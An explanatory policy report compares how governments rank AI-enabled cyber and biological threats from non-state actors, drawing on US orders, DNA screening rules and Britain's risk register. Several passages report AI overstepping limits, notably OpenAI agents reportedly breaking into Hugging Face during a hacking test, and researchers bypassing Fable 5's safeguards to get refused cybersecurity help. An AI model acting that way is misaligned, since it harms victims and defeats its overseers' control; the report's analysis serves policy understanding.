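# How governments rank the cyber and biological threats that AI opens to non-state actors

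## What does it mean to rank one threat above another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software and explain scientific papers are useful to almost everyone, including people who mean harm. Governments worry most about their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks. In a cyberattack, someone breaks into a computer system to steal, extort, spy or disrupt. In a biological attack, someone spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin. Both have long required skills that few people have, and officials fear that AI will put those skills within reach of criminals, terrorists and lone individuals.

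Governments have limited staff, money and diplomatic attention, so each has to treat one of these threats as more urgent than the other, openly or by default. The two are hard to compare because cyberattacks happen all the time and mostly do modest damage, while biological attacks are very rare and could kill a great many people.

### Who the attackers are and what AI adds

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands, defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* says this is broader than "terrorist". In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection, Kyle Chan includes individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations.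 Because the Council's definition depends on lawful authority, a government scientist who smuggles material out of a state laboratory for private reasons would presumably count too.

In practice, state and non-state threats can be hard to tell apart. Some governments leave hacking to proxies, groups that share their aims or take their direction while staying formally separate, and others pay hackers for hire. In its Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) expects cyber operations from Iranian proxies. It also describes North Korean state hackers who act much like a criminal gang, stealing cryptocurrency and running ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, argues that the state and non-state worlds are not insulated from each other, because models, cloud services and skilled people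 move between them. Two analysts will therefore report different totals for the non-state threat from the same events if one files an Iran-linked break-in under "Iran" and the other files it under "activists."

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, defines uplift as how much better someone does a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. The result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets its "High" threshold for biological risk by comparison with the tools of 2021, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The safety report also defines "marginal risk" as the danger a release adds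 to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model could give a novice a great deal of uplift over the tools of 2021 and still add almost no marginal risk if an equally capable rival is already on the market.

How people reach a model matters as well as what it can do. Many frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, run on their developers' computers, where the developers can apply safeguards such as training the model to refuse requests, filtering its answers and banning accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this from strictly open-source AI, for which the developer must also release the training data and code. After a developer releases either kind of model, nobody can recall it,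 and Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

Everything so far concerns misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Loss of control is a different danger. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", but other writers use it more loosely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies it to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. That incident may not meet the stricter definition, since the company still had ways to stop its agents. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, a chatbot that slips past one of its own restrictions would qualify.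 The victim of a break-in may be unable to tell whether a criminal or a runaway agent did it, but the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, a developer has to keep attackers away from the model's dangerous abilities, while preventing loss of control requires restraining the model itself.

Attacks by states are a separate category. A government already has trained staff, laboratories and money, so the same model probably adds less to what it can do, and fear of retaliation may hold it back. But regulators do not always distinguish state from non-state attackers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats "CBRN uplift", meaning help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as one class of risk, whether the help goes to a state or to anyone else.

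### From intent and capability to a number

Security analysts commonly break a threat into intent, capability and opportunity, and an attack needs all three. Intent is the wish to do a particular kind of harm. Capability is the skill, money and equipment to do it. Opportunity is an opening, such as a server with a known flaw or a supplier that does not check its customers.

AI acts most directly on capability. It also affects opportunity, because hundreds or thousands of AI agents can search for security holes in parallel, as Chan describes, though defenders can run the same search and close the holes first. AI changes intent least, but some people who wish to do harm never try because success looks hopeless, and access to a capable assistant may lead them to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) accounts for this by multiplying the number of attackers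 by the attempts each one makes. In the model, AI generally raised this total, but lowered it for espionage by the most capable class of attacker.

Risk modellers turn these parts into a formula. Anterola and colleagues use it for both cyber and biological misuse:

**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

The first term depends mostly on intent. The second depends mostly on capability and opportunity, and capability also affects the third. The result is an average over many imagined years, not a prediction for any single year. To find what AI contributes, modellers calculate the product with and without AI and take the difference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same comparison. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how people access the model. They give public access through the developer's servers a value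 of 1 and restricted access a lower value, and they allow open weights a value above 1.

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real attack. An attempt rate of 0.1 means one attempt every ten years.

| | Frequent attack | Rare attack | Rare attack with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Harm per success (units) | 2 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
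| Expected yearly harm (units) | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

The frequent attack ranks first by expected harm, 200 units to 100, but the rare attack ranks first by worst-case harm because one success does 50,000 times as much damage. Both rankings are valid. A finance ministry adding up annual losses would want the first, and an official responsible for preventing a national disaster would want the second.

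If AI raises the rare attack's chance of success from 1% to 10%, its expected harm rises to 1,000 units and it ranks above the frequent attack. The two tie at 2%, and nobody can estimate the success rate of something this rare to within a factor of two, so the ranking by expected harm was unreliable even before AI changed the odds. AI would presumably help the frequent attacker too. If it doubled both the number of attempts and their success rate, the frequent attack's expected harm would reach 800 units, and the rare attack would rank higher only if its chance of success exceeded 8%.

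The historical record gives little warning of such a reversal. The frequent attack succeeds about a hundred times a year, so analysts can watch the trend. The rare attack succeeds on average once in a thousand years before AI and once in a hundred years after. There would be about a 90% chance that it never succeeded in the first ten years after the change.

In most attacks, the attacker has to get through several stages, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of passing each one to get the overall chance of success. Suppose there are three stages with chances of 50%, 10% and 20% (also invented), which give 1% overall. If AI makes the first stage certain, the total rises only to 2%. To bring it to 10%, AI must also help with a harder stage, raising the second from 10% to 50%. In their biological model, some barriers are informational, while others are physical or depend on tacit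 knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Much of the dispute over AI and biological weapons is about which of those barriers AI can lower. Where an attacker can choose among several routes through a stage, the chance of passing it is higher than any one route suggests, so multiplying the chances for single routes understates the danger.

Real inputs are much less certain than the numbers in the table. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from a global baseline of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that AI would add roughly $68 billion a year in harm if a highly capable model were open to the public. They present this as an illustration, because many of the inputs are their own assumptions and they count no benefit from defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the total comes from ordinary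 crime such as phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to give a figure, though other researchers have attempted forecasts.

### Where a government's ranking shows

Governments seldom publish a ranked list, but an observer can infer their priorities from the threat assessments they issue, the AI capabilities that trigger their rules, the money and staff they assign, and the subjects they raise in talks with other governments. These can suggest different rankings without the government being confused or insincere. For example, a government might give cybercrime the most space in its annual assessment, which is meant to describe the coming year, but write its strictest AI rules around biological weapons because those rules are meant to prevent a catastrophe.

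Most threat assessments list threats without ranking them. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021) warns that the order of its topics "does not necessarily indicate their relative importance". Outsiders still read a ranking into such lists. *Additional Thoughts on the DNI's Annual Threat Assessment* (2015), published on the security-law site Lawfare, treated that year's topics as a "rank ordering", with cyber first and weapons of mass destruction fourth. Sometimes the order reflects how an agency divides its work. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, arranged its *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023) around its own missions, such as border security and critical infrastructure. That assessment also looks mainly at the next year, and the rare attack in the table has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in any single year before any AI help.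 Officials writing for that horizon therefore have good reason to focus on the attacks that are certain to happen.

Rules for AI developers tend to focus instead on the worst case. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53 the billion-dollar figure applies to a single incident, so a million separate frauds that together cost several billion dollars would not count, while one outbreak that killed 60 people would. The test therefore excludes the kind of harm that makes up most of the $68 billion cyber estimate.

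Spending is harder to interpret. Budgets partly reflect priorities, since money committed to one threat is not available for another, but they also depend on what the remedy costs and which agencies already exist. Defending thousands of government networks takes permanent staff, however dangerous officials think cyber threats are compared with biological ones. Laboratories used to detect natural epidemics would also help against a deliberate one, and their budgets may never be labelled as biological defence.

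In talks between governments, the choice of threats to discuss also depends on what the other side is willing to talk about. Zheng Lefeng, also writing in the Brookings collection, argues that non-state misuse is an easier subject for China and the United States than military or economic affairs, since neither country has to limit its own AI development. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury officials signalled that he and President Xi would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors", as Hass and Chan recount in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. That phrase refers to a type of attacker but not to any weapon, so it doesn't rank cyber and biological threats.

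## How does the United States rank these threats?

The US government has not published a ranking of cyber and biological threats, but its 2026 documents emphasize cyber more, most clearly where they deal with AI. President Trump's main order on frontier models sets its threshold by hacking ability alone and does not mention biology. Federal officials have also acted on biological weapons, but mainly through rules on who may sell DNA to government-funded scientists.

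### The intelligence agencies' annual assessment

US law requires the intelligence agencies to report each year on threats to the country. In the March 2026 report, which mainly covers the next twelve months, the U.S. Intelligence Community lists its "top concerns" for American territory as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a category that includes biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not on that list, but in a later chapter the agencies warn of "critical threats" to American networks and infrastructure from hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and from ransomware groups.

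This does not show that the agencies rank WMD above cyber threats, because the homeland chapter's details on WMD are about missiles and don't mention disease. The agencies expect the number of missiles threatening the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

Ransomware groups are the only non-state actors in the warning about critical threats. The agencies say these groups are moving to faster, high-volume attacks, which defenders find harder to spot and contain. They also describe other cybercriminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) as increasingly aggressive. The 2025 edition covered ransomware in a chapter on transnational criminals, alongside drug traffickers, so the 2026 edition places these gangs among more prominent actors. The new placement means little, because the order of topics seems to follow politics at least as closely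 as it follows the threat. The 2024 edition opened with rival states, the 2025 edition with criminals and terrorists, and the 2026 edition with the border and drugs.

The agencies write almost entirely about governments when they discuss chemical and biological weapons. They judge that most states with such programmes developed the weapons for limited uses such as targeted killings. They also judge that China, North Korea and Russia probably still know how to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. The agencies warn in one sentence that advances in synthetic biology, gene editing and related fields could lead to "novel biological threats" or to accidental releases. That sentence is in a passage on state programmes and does not mention terrorists or AI.

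The terrorism chapter covers much simpler violence. The agencies consider a lone attacker already living in the United States the most likely threat, and their main example is the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. They describe al-Qaeda and ISIS as much weaker than at their peaks and increasingly reliant on recruiting Americans online. They do not mention a biological attack by such a recruit, with or without AI, anywhere in the document.

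AI-assisted hacking hardly appears either. The chapter on AI deals mostly with advanced chips, military uses and competition from China, and includes one remark that AI could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. The cyber chapter never mentions AI. The assessment therefore shows how seriously the agencies take hacking and state weapons programmes, but not which of them the agencies think AI will make worse.

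The gap has ordinary explanations. The agencies stopped taking in new information on 14 March 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and its unusual hacking ability. The assessment also looks only twelve months ahead, so it gives little space to an attack that nobody expects within the year. Finally, this is the public version, and the agencies offer policymakers more in classified briefings, where the ranking may differ.

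### An executive order about hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a hostile account from a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to the alarm over Mythos in April. An earlier draft asked AI companies for 90 days of early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump dropped that draft in May and signed a version that asks for up to 30 days.

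The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out a process for new models:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
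2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with any other trusted partner.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

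Every step is voluntary for the developer, and Trump included a clause stating that the section creates no licensing or permit requirement.

The threshold does not depend on biological capability, so a model that could coach a novice through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. This omission may matter little for general-purpose models, because the models that are best at one of these tasks tend to be good at the other. It matters more for biological design tools (AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or organisms), because a cyber test would never pick them up.

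In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA's double role, in which its director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do secret work for the Defense Department, check the assessments.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury. AI tools can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organisations may be scanning the same programs at once. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. CISA would have been the obvious agency to lead it. TechTarget, a technology publication, calls the Treasury's lead unusual and suggests that the government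 may be thinking of banks in particular. Funding for the clearinghouse is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury made no specific request to fund it in 2027.

Most of the remaining provisions also concern cyber defence. Agencies are to protect their own networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Only one section, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", is aimed directly at non-state attackers. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. No comparable section covers people who use AI to work on pathogens, although other federal laws already make biological weapons a crime.

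### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the voluntary process into a working framework. A White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline, but the official would not say what the framework contained (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three days later, White House staff went through it with AI companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

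The public knows the framework's contents only from the order and press reports. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios expected it to cover the 30-day access and the handling of company secrets: confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, and protection against insiders who might leak or steal a model. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* describes the tests as measures of offensive cyber ability. The threshold score, the list of covered models and the names of the trusted partners are secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) reported the same on 13 October.

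Every detail that has come out so far is about cyber, but the framework could also cover biology. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* described it as likely to mirror evaluations of advanced models that were already under way, and some of the government's testing extends to biological risk.

The government's actions in June support the same conclusion. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed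 to refuse. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, in effect arguing that the marginal risk was close to zero. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, after nineteen days.

At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Officials were willing to take a popular product off the market over a hacking risk that many specialists thought ordinary. There is no public record of them doing the same over a biological risk. But no model's biological safeguards failed as publicly, so it is unclear whether officials would have tolerated such a failure.

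### The national security memorandum

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which governs the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The public text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about adopting AI faster. Officials must speed up purchasing, bring in models from several suppliers and build secure computing centres. They must also make sure no company can switch off or alter a system that troops depend on. The text discusses threats from foreign competitors and from companies that might withhold their technology, but it does not mention criminals, terrorists or biological weapons.

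The memorandum does give the intelligence and defence agencies one defensive task that bears on misuse. They are to help AI companies protect their most advanced technology, including against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If a stolen or copied model circulated without its safeguards, criminals could benefit along with the rival state. But the memorandum treats theft and copying as a problem of national advantage.

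Trump rescinded and replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, summarises Biden's text as a programme for safe AI development, national security uses and international AI governance. Biden had also ordered tests of whether frontier models could help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons. The public text of the replacement contains no equivalent order, but it calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due in early September. Biological weapons would be a natural subject for that annex.

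### Where biology stands beside cyber

The Trump administration has sometimes included biological threats. In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of biological and other mass-casualty weapons. The plan's biosecurity passage acknowledged that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. The plan proposed that the government test frontier models for the whole range of risks, and that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The plan was not binding, so its effect depends on what agencies did afterwards.

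The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, became responsible for the testing. When the department renamed the centre in June 2025, it made cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons priorities. CAISI therefore has a broader remit than the NSA's classified tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with it in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security concerns as the subjects of the tests.

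However, CAISI cannot restrict a model, whatever it finds, and the executive order gives NIST only a consulting role in the new process. In July the Atlantic Council described the centre as underfunded and without a confirmed director, and argued that it should lead the government's evaluations because its work is more open than the NSA's. CAISI has the public mandate to look at biology but only gives advice, while the agencies responsible for cyber defence, intelligence and finance set the threshold.

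The firmest action on biology is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence a customer sends, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that do the same. Screening compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and verifies the customer's identity. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the federal rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of research funding under Biden's 2023 order on AI. The White House science office (OSTP) issued the detailed rules in April 2024. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presents them as a way to manage the risks of AI.

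On 5 May 2025, the Trump administration ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 rules, as the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) notes in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, on 3 June 2026, one day after Trump signed the cyber order, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026). Few people opposed the idea. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that both parties saw screening as a national security matter and that the industry wanted it written into law. Gridlock in Congress and limits on agencies' legal powers were bigger obstacles.

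The US government issued a new national policy on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The requirements phase in over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

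The policy is a weak defence against non-state attackers because it requires suppliers to screen only federally funded customers, and terrorists are unlikely to be among them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will choose to screen all their customers once they have to screen the funded ones, which would make dangerous sequences harder for a skilled lone attacker to obtain. That seems plausible, since running two systems would be awkward, but the policy does not require it. Esvelt also criticises the exemption for sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rules do not apply outside the United States, exclude machines already in use and do not address ways of altering organisms without synthetic DNA.

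*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, urges Congress to extend the system to all buyers and notes that the text for such a law already exists. Enforcement is also a concern, and falls largely to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its programme page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, lists deliberate misuse of synthetic DNA among the risks. Endy warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and is not certain to get the money for it.

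### China as the greater risk

Some officials would rank another threat above both hackers and biological terrorists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department runs the clearinghouse, argued in June 2026 that the greatest risk was China taking the lead in AI. The U.S. intelligence agencies give that view some support in their assessment. They call China the most capable competitor in AI and believe that it aims to overtake the United States by 2030.

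Delaying an American model by a month may deny criminals a useful tool, but it also makes American companies lose time against their Chinese rivals. Anyone who fears the rivals more than the criminals will want short, voluntary reviews, which is what Trump signed. The Fable 5 shutdown is harder to reconcile with that priority, since it took a leading American product away from its customers for nearly three weeks.

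Open-weight models raise both concerns. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

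Those remedies would reduce dependence on China but do little about misuse. Federal contracting rules would not affect a ransomware gang, which could download an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one. The 30-day review is also limited because it relies on developers choosing to cooperate with Washington.

### More dangerous, or easier to measure?

Officials may have emphasized cyber because they believe AI-assisted hacking is the more dangerous threat, or because it is more immediate and easier to measure. The documents are consistent with either explanation.

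The warning about "critical threats", the shutdown of Fable 5 and the absence of biology from both June documents support the idea that the administration considers cyber threats more dangerous than biological ones. So does the speed of its work, since it finished its framework for cyber testing in 60 days but took eighteen months to replace the DNA rules. That comparison is a little unfair, though, because a voluntary arrangement with a few willing companies is much easier to write than binding rules for laboratories across the country.

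The timing fits the other explanation better. Ransomware was already a critical threat in March, when the agencies did not mention AI in their cyber chapter. By June the president had issued an order. The damage hackers could do had changed little in those three months, but Anthropic had demonstrated a new model's capabilities.

Measurement also affects the ranking, because a model's hacking ability is easier to test than its ability to help someone make a pathogen. Testers can run a model against a copy of a computer network and see whether it gets in. To learn whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, they need volunteers, a laboratory and weeks of work, and they have to stop well short of having anyone make one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order's main achievement as a benchmark that can show when a model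 has crossed a dangerous threshold. Officials could promise such a benchmark for hacking in 60 days, but they could hardly have promised one for biology that quickly.

Early access is also more useful against hackers than against biological attacks. With 30 days' notice, a bank can use the new model to find and fix holes in its own software, but no hospital could prepare for an unknown disease in that time. For biology it makes more sense to control the materials, which is roughly what the DNA policy does. It is therefore less surprising that an order about early access leaves out biology.

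On balance, the public evidence favours the nearer-and-easier explanation, and it does not show that American officials regard a biological attack as the lesser danger. The secret annex or the agencies' classified assessments could overturn that judgement. Either way, a model with sharply improved biological ability but ordinary hacking ability would cross no publicly known federal threshold. Any check on its release would have to come from the developer's own policy, CAISI's advice or state laws such as California's SB 53.

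## How do Britain, the European Union and China rank them?

Of these three governments, Britain comes closest to publishing a ranking. It scores cyberattacks and attacks with weapons of mass destruction for likelihood and impact, on the same scales it uses for floods and pandemics. The European Union and China name both threats in their main AI safety documents without ranking one above the other. China has declared an order of security priorities, but it places political security ahead of both threats.

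### Britain's scores

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance of it happening at least once, within two years for deliberate attacks and within five for accidents and natural hazards. They also score its impact from 1 to 5.

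The scores below come from the matrix in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The death ranges come from the scale in the government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025). CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Scenario | Chance within two years | Impact | Deaths at that impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 5–25% | 3 (moderate) | 41–200 |
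| Smaller CBRN attack | 5–25% | 2 (limited) | 9–40 |
| Medium CBRN attack | 1–5% | 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 |
| Larger CBRN attack | apparently below 1% | 5 (catastrophic) | more than 1,000 |

The cyberattack ranks above the two bigger CBRN attacks on likelihood and below them on impact. Comparing expected deaths doesn't settle the order, because each band on both scales is roughly five times the one below it. The cyberattack is about five times as likely as the medium CBRN attack and about a fifth as deadly, so multiplying the ends of the bands gives between 2 and 50 expected deaths for each. If the larger CBRN attack has a chance of 0.2% to 1%, its range also starts at 2 expected deaths but has no upper limit, because the top impact band has none. Anyone who thinks a large attack could kill a hundred thousand people will rank it first.

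This arithmetic is rough because the impact score also reflects economic damage, disruption to services and other kinds of harm, so a scenario can score 3 without killing anyone. The government still expects that cyberattacks could kill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new scenario in which attackers break into one or more data centres. The scenario allows for up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. New scenarios for attacks on a water company and on police systems have the same scores.

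The bigger limitation for this comparison is that the public scores cover CBRN attacks as a group. An engineered virus, unlike a nerve agent released in a station, could keep spreading after the attacker had been caught. According to the 2025 register, officials group the most sensitive risks and plot an average of their scores. The classified version may well plot biological attack separately.

The method also tends to leave out the event that biosecurity specialists fear most, a terrorist group starting a pandemic with an AI model's help. Officials discard highly unlikely extremes before they score any risks, and this event might count as one. They do include a natural pandemic, which they rate as catastrophic and give a 5–25% chance over five years. In that scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Hospitals would need much the same beds and vaccines for a deliberate outbreak, so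 Britain can prepare for one without estimating how likely it is.

Officials may now consider the larger CBRN attack less likely than they did in 2023, when the register gave it a 1–5% chance, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. They now rate the medium attack as less likely but more harmful than in 2025, when it had a moderate impact and a 5–25% chance. The government says better evidence led to changes in several terrorist and state risks, but it doesn't explain each one. Officials score a deliberate attack by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. If they thought AI had already made large CBRN attacks much easier, the likelihood should have risen, but nothing in the published scores suggests that it has.

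It is also unclear how much of this risk comes from non-state actors. The 2025 register placed both CBRN attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure under "Terrorism". But the two British cases in the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* are the poisonings of Alexander Litvinenko in 2006 and Sergei Skripal in 2018, which Britain blamed on the Russian state. According to the same 2023 text, terrorists are more likely to use knives, vehicles or explosives than CBRN materials.

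### Where AI enters the register

The British government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem that makes sudden emergencies more likely or more serious, just as climate change makes floods worse. It does not give AI its own likelihood or impact score. Departments must show how chronic risks affect the emergencies they are responsible for. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the government's separate study of these problems, has one chapter on AI under technology and another on engineering biology (the design of organisms for practical uses) under biosecurity. AI-assisted work on pathogens belongs to both.

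The 2026 guide uses cyberattacks as its example of how AI affects a sudden risk. According to the guide, AI can automate these attacks, making them faster and more efficient, and can "lower the barrier for entry". The guide makes no similar comment about CBRN attacks. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, also said that AI gives criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in this edition of the register, which include interference in democracy and several cyber threats but no new kind of CBRN attack.

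The scored risks do not include loss of control of AI. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include such scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister replied that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk. That position seems odd given that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed the Manchester Compact, an agreement on human control of AI, to other countries.

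### The National Cyber Security Centre's warnings

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that advises the public and businesses, publishes the most detailed official forecasts of AI-assisted hacking. In its assessments, "likely" means a 55–75% chance and "highly likely" means 80–90%.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more state and non-state attackers the ability to break into systems. It expected AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use in an attack, and expected a growing divide between organisations that kept up and those that didn't. But it considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging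 Face in July 2026, which makes that last judgement look too cautious, though this happened during a test and no criminal was behind it.

The NCSC's successor report, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends the forecast to 2028. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, described its main concern in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thinks that by 2028 attackers will likely be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across the country's critical infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports a similar warning about AI-powered malware.

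Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne expects more incidents because AI can find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. Horne doesn't claim that AI has invented new kinds of attack. The number of known weaknesses has grown. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that use such flaws. The warning is therefore a forecast based on what AI can do, and the damage may be smaller if defenders install the patches quickly.

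The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Those gains are enough for a criminal gang that already attacks as many companies as it can handle to reach many more victims.

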